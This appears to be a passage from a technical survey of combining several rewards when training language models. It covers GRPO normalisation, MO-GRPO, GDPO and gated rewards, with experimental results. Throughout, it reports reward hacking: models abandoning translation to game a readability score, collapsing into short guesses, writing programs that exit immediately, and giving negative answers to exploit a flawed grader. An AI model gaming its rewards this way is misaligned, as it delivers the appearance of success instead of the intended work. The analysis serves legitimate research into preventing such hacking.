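| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vector Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| Added penalty for failed journeys | 10 | 20 |
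| Statistics about all journeys | 15 | 20 |
| Commitment to a whole policy before departure | 14 | 20 |

However, only the last remedy, committing to a whole policy, is reliable. When Ding and colleagues added one more stop to the outward journey, the penalty method found the best policy in none of 20 runs. When they swapped the times of the two legs, so that the best policy was to take the indirect route out and the direct route back, the statistics method also failed every time. Committing to a whole policy works because it removes the decision at planet B, but the agent has to evaluate each policy separately. Space Traders has nine policies, while a problem with ten states and three actions in each would have 59,049.

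Thresholds also magnify errors in the values. Q-learning tends to overestimate, which is often harmless under a weighted sum because adding the same amount to every option leaves the ranking unchanged. Vamplew and colleagues tested other rules on ten policies for a submarine that trades treasure against time. One policy collects 18.5 units of treasure in 14 steps. If the rule sets a limit of 13 steps and otherwise maximises treasure, this policy ranks eighth. Overestimating every value by 2.5 moves it to first place, because it then appears to take only 11.5 steps. With larger errors, almost all choices under the threshold rule were wrong. A policy that hacks the time reward to appear a step or two faster would benefit in the same way.

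Methods that adjust the policy directly, without choosing each action by its stored value, avoid many of these problems. They can apply any rule to the complete return of an episode. Language-model training usually works this way because it scores the finished answer, so a designer can, for example, use the lowest of an answer's scores without keeping running totals. A requirement on the average over many answers is still difficult, since whether the model meets it cannot be judged from a single answer.

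### How the cost grows with the number of channels

Storing one value per channel is cheap. With known weights, ten channels need about ten times as many predictions as one channel, and often much less extra computation if the predictions share a network. Covering all possible priorities is another matter. If the weights add up to 1 and the designer wants to try them in steps of 0.1, the number of combinations is:

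| Channels | Combinations of weights |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 8 | 19,448 |
| 16 | 3,268,760 |

Clever searches and adjustable networks do not have to try every combination, but the growth in combinations as objectives are added still affects them. Park and Sung note that most standard tests have only two to four objectives, so it is unclear how well existing methods work with more.

Park and Sung's remedy is to compress the reward vector **r** into a shorter vector A**r**, where each entry is a different weighted sum of the original channels. Training adjusts the matrix A. They proved that if all the numbers in A are positive, every policy that is best for some positive weights on the shorter vector is on the Pareto front of the original one. A negative number could reward the agent for making a channel worse. In tests that included an environment with sixteen objectives, the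 method did better than standard compression techniques, which lack this guarantee.

Compressing reward channels into sums works best when the channels rise and fall together. It takes away some of the designer's control, because they can no longer change the weight of one channel without affecting others in the same sum. Within each sum, a policy can still inflate one channel to make up for another.

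### Steering language models

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) describes several ways to let users of a language model choose among trade-offs. One is to train separate copies of the model on different rewards and mix them, for instance by averaging their parameters in the proportions the user wants. Another is to include the reward weights in the model's input during training and use the same weights to compute the reward, so that the user can request any combination later.

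The two methods probably lead to reward hacking in different ways. A copy trained only on brevity has no other reward channel to offset that one, so it may learn to give uselessly short answers, and mixing it with the other copies would carry over some of that behaviour. A model that takes the reward weights as input usually trains on several channels at once, but the same problem can arise when nearly all the weight is on one channel.

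Lu and colleagues change the reward weights during training because language models learn some qualities much faster than others. With fixed weights, training keeps optimizing for a quality that has stopped improving. They tested their method mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using three channels that rewarded correct answers, short answers and clear steps.

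Their simpler method keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor that depends on recent progress. After each training step, it tests the model and calculates how much the new scores add to the *hypervolume*, the volume of score combinations that at least one version of the model so far has matched or beaten. If the increase is ΔHV, the factor is

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV).

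The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the factor is 0.5 when the model has made no progress and approaches 2 as progress increases. With weights that favoured accuracy, the method improved all three average scores under two of the three training algorithms. But with equal weights under REINFORCE, an older algorithm, accuracy and clarity fell slightly.

The improvement under the other algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is hard to explain. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. In its usual form it divides by the spread of their rewards, so multiplying all the rewards by the same factor does not change the scores. Unless Lu and colleagues left out that division, the improvement was probably due to chance.

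The more ambitious method sets the weights itself. For each channel i it computes the gradient **g**ᵢ, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that channel fastest. The channel's influence is

Iᵢ = **g**ᵢ · (**g**₁ + … + **g**_K),

which is large if the channel is improving quickly or if improving it also helps the others. The method multiplies each weight by e^(ηIᵢ/μ), where η and μ control the speed of change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and brevity are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1). Their sum is (3, 1), so the influences are 7, 4 and −1. Starting from equal weights with η/μ = 0.1, one update gives accuracy a weight of 0.46, clarity 0.34 and brevity 0.21.

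In the experiments, the weight on brevity also fell quickly, to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The average scores under GRPO were:

| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted by influence | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

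Answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. Under REINFORCE, accuracy rose to 80.2%, compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weights. For two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights helped little.

Lu and colleagues argue that changing the reward weights during training can reach trade-offs that fixed weights miss. But a policy in a concave region of the Pareto front is not optimal under any weights, so training may pass through it but nothing keeps it there. The better scores more likely come from focusing training on the objectives that can still improve.

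The experiments did not test for reward hacking, and the method could make it better or worse. A trick that the model learns quickly will produce a large gradient while it spreads, which raises the weight on the channel that rewards it. Once the trick has spread, the gradient shrinks and the other channels gain weight. The method also ignores how important each quality is. A safety channel on which the model rarely fails would produce small gradients and lose weight, even though the designer may have included it to prevent failures that have not happened yet.

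## Putting several rewards on the same scale when training language models

GRPO rescales rewards before it updates the policy, so training does not always apply the weights that a designer chose. With several reward channels, rescaling can give one channel most of the influence or make very different results look the same.

### How GRPO works

For each prompt, GRPO takes five steps:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current policy, typically between 4 and 16.
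2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. Make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In symbols, answer j with score rⱼ has the advantage

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean) / standard deviation.

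Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.5) gives advantages of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The group mean replaces the critic used in older methods, so no second network has to be trained.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size, which makes updates larger for prompts whose scores vary less. The drawback is that small differences may be noise, yet scores of 0.501 and 0.499 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that updates become noisier as the variance of the reward shrinks.

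### Rewards with a larger spread have more influence

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much influence each reward then has. Let R be the total and σ its standard deviation. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward Rᵢ, and Xᵢ the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. In a large group, the advantage is A = (R − mean)/σ, so its covariance with Rᵢ is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/σ. The standard deviation of A is 1, so dividing by σᵢ gives the correlation:

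Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ).

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is σᵢ/σ, its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For example, if two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then mostly follows the second reward, even if the designer considers the two equally important and their spreads differ only because of the units.

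Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, multi-objective GRPO or MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = (R₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + … + (R_K − mean_K)/σ_K.

The variance of this sum is K + Y, where Y adds up the correlations between every reward and every other. The correlation between reward i and the advantage becomes

(1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y),

where Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others. For uncorrelated rewards this is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for each of two rewards, whatever their units.

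### Translations that stopped being translations

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured the accuracy of the translation, and the other, jReadability, measured how easy the Japanese was to read. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the results with the original model's translations. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

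| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability measure penalises difficult Japanese words. The policy trained with GRPO learned to avoid such words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it rewrote a sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, which scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy. MO-GRPO's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

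Suppose a group contains three copies of the Japanese version and one of the English sentence. The total reward is 1.09 for each Japanese copy and 1.56 for the English sentence, so GRPO gives the English sentence an advantage of 1.5. MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately, so the English sentence gets 1.5 for readability and −1.5 for accuracy, which cancel out. MO-GRPO therefore neither rewards nor penalises the trick in this group.

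The results for translation into Chinese were similar. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Most of the benefit of rescaling disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues closed the loophole in the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in other languages. With the repaired reward, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, and the judge preferred GRPO's outputs to those of the original model 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

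Standardising rewards within each group may not be necessary. Ichihara and colleagues also tried scaling each reward by a mean and standard deviation measured once, on older data. This prevented the hacking too, and worked almost as well. Fixed figures are difficult to use because the spread of scores depends on the text. For example, Llama's accuracy scores varied about twice as much on social media posts as on speech.

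The hacking was weaker in two larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO improved readability without reducing accuracy, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

The judge's preferences are harder to interpret. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. This preference was presumably based on something neither reward measured. Ichihara and colleagues did not check the judge's verdicts with human readers.

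### Different results with the same advantage

Adding the rewards first also discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, illustrate this with groups of two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, standardises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does. If the rewards are for correctness and brevity, in that order, some of the possible groups are:

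| First answer | Second answer | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When GRPO compares two answers and one earns no reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, gives it twice the advantage for earning both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish reward vectors with the same weighted total, whereas standardising each reward separately usually can.

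It does not always do so, as the last row shows. Liu and colleagues wrongly state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three answers with rewards of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whenever two yes-or-no rewards add up to 1 for every answer, their standardised values are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

When GDPO separates answers with equal totals, it favours the rarer success, which is not necessarily the one the designer cares about more. Suppose one of four answers is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is neither correct nor short. The first three have the same total, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each short one. If instead two answers were correct and long and one was short and wrong, the short one would get 0.63.

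GDPO then rescales the summed advantages over the whole batch of prompts so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to designing molecules, also reports that the step is important for stable training.

### Tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool use, the model had to choose software functions and fill in their parameters. One reward, between −3 and 3, scored how well its calls matched the correct ones, and the other, 0 or 1, checked the format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy averaged 32.8% under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% under GDPO and 76.3% under GRPO. The gains were smaller at 3 billion parameters. Because the two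 rewards had such different ranges, the test does not show how much of the improvement came from equalising their spread and how much from preserving distinctions.

Leaving out GRPO's division would also distinguish totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2), giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1 respectively. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, accuracy was 29.3% and no answer had the correct format. A likely reason is that the division had been enlarging the updates on prompts where only the format varied.

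In mathematics, both rewards were 0 or 1: one for a correct answer and one for using no more than 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
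| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five sets of problems and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1. Under both methods, the smallest model learned to give short answers within about 100 steps but lost accuracy. It then regained more of that accuracy with GDPO, while GRPO's correctness reward began to fall again after about 400 steps.

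For programming, Liu and colleagues first rewarded the share of tests a program passed, and also rewarded brevity if it passed them all. GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four sets of problems, with about the same number of overlong answers. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors on all four sets and fewer of its answers were too long.

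### Later comparisons

Other researchers have reproduced some of these gains. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, repeated the tool-use comparison on a newer version of the test. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4% and correct formatting from 81.0% to 97.1%. Nearly all of the formatting improvement came from tasks with several turns of conversation.

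In mathematics, however, they found that after 50 training steps GDPO was between 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points less accurate than GRPO on all three models. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers, but also a slightly smaller share of answers that were both correct and short enough. These results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, who trained for 500 steps and saw GRPO deteriorate only late in training. GDPO's advantage in mathematics may therefore be that it is more stable over long runs.

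In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to write code, with seven rewards for goals ranging from correct formatting to passing every test. They measured the share of programs that passed, averaged over four sets of problems. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, did better than both at every size, with an average pass rate 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO's. It keeps GRPO's weighted total and changes only the divisor. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so rewards on a large scale largely determine GRPO's divisor. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations. All answers to a prompt share the same divisor, so this changes how strongly training responds to each prompt but not which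 answers it favours. Balancing prompts better may therefore help as much as balancing rewards better.

*What Broke & Why* describes training an agent that answers questions by searching, with five rewards standardised separately using the author's own variant rather than NVIDIA's method. None of the four versions he tried did better than a single gated reward. He attributes this to correlations between the rewards. Good searches find better evidence but also cost more. If the agent is penalised for cost, standardising separately gives that penalty as much influence as the gain in correctness, and the two can largely cancel. The evidence is limited because one version ran out of memory and another was unstable.

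### Rewards that rarely vary

Even GDPO does not give every channel equal influence over a whole batch. Zheng and colleagues measured a channel's influence by adding up its squared advantages. In a group of G answers, this sum is G − 1 if the channel's scores differ at all, and 0 otherwise. A channel's total influence is therefore proportional to the share of groups in which its scores vary.

For a yes-or-no reward that each answer earns with probability p, that share is

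1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 answers per group, a reward with a 50% success rate varies within almost every group, while one with a 99% success rate varies within only 15% of them. This lack of variation may be harmless for a brevity reward but is more worrying for a safety reward. The unsafe answers that do appear are still penalized strongly, since a single unsafe answer among 16 gets an advantage of −3.75 on the safety reward.

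Zheng and colleagues give more weight to channels that vary less often. They multiply a channel's advantages by √(π_max/π), up to a limit of 5, where π is the share of groups in which that channel varies and π_max is the highest share for any channel. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, 99% of the training answers met the length limit by step 50, compared with step 142 under GDPO. But accuracy at step 50 was 56.0%, against GDPO's 57.5%. A version that strengthened only the positive advantages reached 58.3% accuracy and met the length target almost as quickly.

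Another successor they tested, DVAO, instead weights each standardised reward by its standard deviation within the group, which largely restores the differences in spread that GDPO removes. In mathematics, it was more accurate than GDPO on all three models, but in tool use it did better on one model and worse on the other. These results leave it unclear whether a reward that varies more should be given more weight.

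### Equal influence is a choice

Standardising each reward and adding the results treats every reward as equally important. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong when one reward measures safety and another style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. In the group with one English sentence, a readability gain of 0.01 would have offset the loss of accuracy as fully as the actual gain of 0.59. If a reward normally varies little and is easy to manipulate, standardising it strengthens the incentive to manipulate it.

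Two conflicting rewards can also stall learning. In another of Ichihara and colleagues' tests, one reward came from a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result for conflicting goals, but the training achieved very little.

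Near-duplicate rewards also distort the balance. Suppose two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.94, as helpfulness and correctness did in HelpSteer2, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The MO-GRPO formula then gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.88 for each of the similar rewards and 0.45 for the third.

A designer who wants some rewards to have more influence than others has to apply the weights after standardising. Multiplying a reward by 0.1 before standardising has no effect, because its standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Hu and colleagues' weights for seven coding rewards ranged from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. Standardising the weighted rewards would give those two rewards equal influence.

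Applying weights after standardising each reward lets a small weight limit a reward's influence even when no other reward varies within the group. In ordinary GRPO, the weight has no effect in that case. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1, and all four answers in a group are wrong but one is short. The totals are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, exactly as if brevity had full weight. Standardising first would give the short answer an advantage of only 0.15 before the batch-wide rescaling. Li and colleagues point out that a small weight in ordinary GRPO therefore offers no protection on hard prompts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Training collapsed at every size of that reward over a tenfold range.

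Liu and colleagues found that moderately changing the reward weights had little effect when one reward was much easier to earn. They found that giving the easy reward only for correct answers worked better. In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed when they added an easy auxiliary reward.

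## Keeping an easy reward from displacing the main one

Adding a reward can make a model worse at its main task even when the new reward is accurate and measures something desirable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. One test problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4. A model trained only for correctness found this in 205 tokens, while the model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered "1" in eight tokens.

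### Why the shortcut wins

Li and colleagues explain this with a model of a single prompt and two yes-or-no rewards, a primary one for the main task and an auxiliary one for a desirable extra. The policy can do nothing useful, take a shortcut that aims at the auxiliary reward, or make an honest effort at the task. In their main example, the outcomes are:

| | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
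|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest effort | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% |

The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one 10% of the time, so its two rewards add up to 1.10 on average. Honest effort earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the auxiliary one 10% of the time, for an average of 1.01. If the true objective weights the primary reward at 0.9 and the auxiliary one at 0.1, honest effort is worth 0.83 and the shortcut 0.19.

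The shortcut has the higher sum because it never fails completely, while honest effort earns nothing 9% of the time. In general, let η be the chance of earning both rewards, which the model assumes is the same for the shortcut and for honest effort. Let ρ be the chance that honest effort earns the primary reward when it does not earn both. If f(1,0) is the total for one reward and f(0,0) the total for none, the shortcut's lead is

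(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. The formula holds for every *symmetric* rule, meaning one that gives the same total when the two channels swap scores.

Li and colleagues proved that if such a rule also gives more for one reward than for none, and at least as much for both as for one, GRPO converges to a policy that always takes the shortcut, whatever policy it starts from. The proof follows the average update and ignores random variation between groups. In one calculation, the policy initially made an honest effort 45% of the time and took the shortcut 5% of the time. Honest effort and the true objective both rose at first, so early results would have looked encouraging. The true objective then fell, and after about 10,000 updates the policy took the shortcut 99% of the time.

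The theorem does not show that an easy extra reward always backfires. If honest effort earned the auxiliary reward 20% of the time instead of 10%, with the same success on the main task, its average sum would be 1.11 and it would beat the shortcut. Preferring the shortcut also counts as hacking only if the designer cares enough about the main task. When the true objective is itself a weighted sum, the shortcut is worse only if ρ times the primary weight exceeds the auxiliary weight.

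*GDEPO* (2026) points out that with more auxiliary rewards, training can directly discourage correct answers. Suppose correctness, format and brevity earn one point each. In a group of four, one answer is correct but long and badly formatted, and the other three are wrong but short and well formatted. The correct answer scores 1 and the others score 2 each, so GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of −1.5 and makes it less likely.

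### What happened in training

Li and colleagues tested several ways of combining correctness and brevity. The differences between the rules are clearest in the reward for each kind of answer. The gated rule, which is their own proposal, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct:

| Answer | Sum | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
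| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They trained each model for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. The results for Qwen3-4B on new problems were:

| Training reward | Solved within four tries | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
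| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Every rule except gating produced a model that wrote a bare answer of about nine tokens, but the rules did not all fail for the same reason. Guessing scores higher than solving under the sum. The guessing model was right 20.7% of the time and always short, so its summed reward averaged 1.21, compared with 1.14 for the gated model.

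By contrast, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guessing model scores 0.28, well below the 0.47 of the model trained on correctness alone. Under the minimum, the guessing model scores 0.21 and the gated model 0.33. In both cases the reward was reasonable, but training got stuck on a policy that scored poorly by it.

The small weight failed because GRPO's rescaling restores the auxiliary reward to full strength whenever all the answers in a group are wrong. Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be to avoid the shortcut in their two-reward model, where answers come in groups of eight and no answer earns both rewards. If honest effort succeeds 90% of the time, any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe. If it succeeds half the time, the auxiliary weight has to be below 0.52 or 0.29 times the primary one, depending on the starting policy. At a 20% success rate,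 even a thousandth of the primary weight leads to the shortcut. Since training problems vary in difficulty, a weight that is safe for most of them can still fail on the hardest.

In the same model, small weights work again if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because any weight below ρ times the primary one is safe. Li and colleagues trained models without the division, but only with equal weights, and those models also collapsed.

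The minimum failed for a different reason. It gives no credit for a long correct solution, and only 0.3% of the original model's answers were both correct and short. A model soon earns reward on easy problems if it starts guessing, but it would have to learn to solve the harder ones before it could learn to solve them briefly.

Such a collapse is hard to reverse. Li and colleagues required at least half of the answers to be short and enforced this with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on brevity that rose or fell as needed. Once the model met the requirement, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training then rewarded only correctness, but the model still gave nine-token answers at the end, presumably because it had stopped producing longer solutions that training could reinforce.

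A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. At a weight of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at a weight of 1 they barely learned anything.

### Worthless rewards and programming tests

In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues added a reward for negative final answers, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. This reward imitates a flaw in a grader rather than a desirable extra. When the two rewards were summed, nearly every answer from Qwen3-4B was negative, and it solved 4.1% of the problems within four tries. With gating, it solved 63.2%, about the same as with the correctness reward alone.

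Here, a weight of 0.9 on the main reward and 0.1 on the auxiliary one protected Qwen3-4B, which reached a solve rate of 0.616. But on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost entirely negative answers. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

When a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters, was trained with the negative-answer reward, its accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone for most of training, then fell from about 0.7 to 0.044. With the brevity reward, it alternated between guessing and solving the problems, and finished with an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.663 under gating and 0.708 with correctness alone.

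For programming, the main reward required a program to pass every test, and the auxiliary one required it to run within a time limit. Some correct programs could finish in under 60 milliseconds, but none could finish in under 3. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within four tries:

| Training reward | Limit of 60 ms | Limit of 3 ms |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.459 | 0.459 |
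| Correctness alone | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Sum | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Gated | 0.595 | 0.585 |

With the 3-millisecond limit, models trained on the sum of the rewards mostly wrote programs that exited immediately. With the 60-millisecond limit, gating cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds without reducing the number of problems solved. The gain was modest, and correct programs that ran faster than a human-written solution were almost as common with the sum (20.1%) as with gating (21.5%). The advantage of gating was that the model could still solve problems that need slower programs.

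### How gating works and what it costs

Li and colleagues call their method *trust-anchored gating*. One channel, the anchor, decides whether the others count. If R_P is the anchor's score and R_A the auxiliary score, both 0 or 1, the reward is

R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ),

where λ sets the value of the extra. The table of answers above uses λ = 1. In the worked example, the shortcut now averages 0.10 and honest effort 0.51. Li and colleagues proved that in their two-reward model GRPO then converges to honest effort from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as honest effort sometimes succeeds.

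The exact value of λ mattered little. As λ varied from 0.25 to 4, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on single answers stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, below the 0.310 it reached with the correctness reward alone.

This drawback may arise partly because a model cannot predict with certainty whether its answer will be correct. Under gating, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short but wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. The gate gave those answers no credit, but the model evidently learned to answer briefly even on problems that needed more work.

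Gating lowered accuracy more for two Llama models, which reached 0.766 when rewarded for correctness alone. With gating and a 128-token limit, the smaller model reached 0.657 and the larger one 0.627. Neither gated model collapsed into guessing, but some ungated rules gave the larger model nearly the same accuracy.

Gating also does not prevent training from making some correct answers less likely. Suppose a group contains two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one wrong answer. With λ = 1, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The long correct answer is below the mean of 0.625, so it becomes less likely. With λ = 0.25, its reward is 0.8, above the new mean of 0.7, so it becomes more likely. A smaller λ is therefore safer while the model is still learning to solve the problems.

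*ETR* (2026), a method for making reasoning more efficient, widens this gap in another way. A wrong answer earns −1, and a correct one earns 1 plus an efficiency bonus, so even a correct answer with no bonus earns 2 points more than a wrong one.

Ignoring length when an answer is wrong also avoids a problem with GRPO, which enlarges small differences in reward. If wrong answers are penalised for length, a one-token difference between two of them can have as much effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. With gating, both wrong answers score zero and the model learns nothing from their lengths. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) goes further and states that such a penalty can make GRPO's advantages grow without limit when the answers are nearly the same length. That is incorrect, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference between the rewards.

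### Gating outside the laboratory test

Li and colleagues used artificial auxiliary rewards and deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. Their brevity limit was also strict, since the model trained on correctness alone used 310 tokens on average. Their results are therefore worth comparing with those of projects that used auxiliary rewards for practical reasons.

In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's accuracy fell as its summed reward rose. The agent had separate rewards for correctness and for basing its answer on the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed requests. By step 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers on new questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The author first suspected that answers were being cut off, but doubling the maximum length did not prevent another collapse.

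He then multiplied the four extra terms by a gate based on F1, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the answer's words match the correct ones. The gate is F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. It is 0 for an answer with no matching words, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. According to the book, this gate stopped the hacking. The benefit more likely comes from partial credit for nearly correct answers than from the smoothness that the book says stable training requires, because GRPO does not differentiate the reward.

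In this case, an agent trained on F1 alone, without the extra terms, also collapsed and made far too many searches. The extra terms were useful, but they needed to depend on the main task. These were small experiments by one practitioner, so they are weaker evidence for gating than a controlled comparison with repeated runs would be.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an industrial model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. Several predictions can be right, so they can't be checked against a single answer. The developers set a quality standard based on past searches, evidence in the shopper's behaviour, a model's judgment and some fixed checks, and rewarded shorter reasoning only among predictions that met it. Compared with training on quality alone, the full reward raised the quality score from 73.2% to 78.6% and cut the median length of the reasoning from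 62 to 14 tokens. The two rewards also differed in other ways, so restricting the brevity reward to predictions that met the standard may account for only part of the improvement.

### Changing the weight or changing the condition

Liu and colleagues directly compared smaller weights with gating. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, keeping the weight on the correctness reward at 1. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a school mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model exceed the limit more often.

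They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, with these results on AIME:

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

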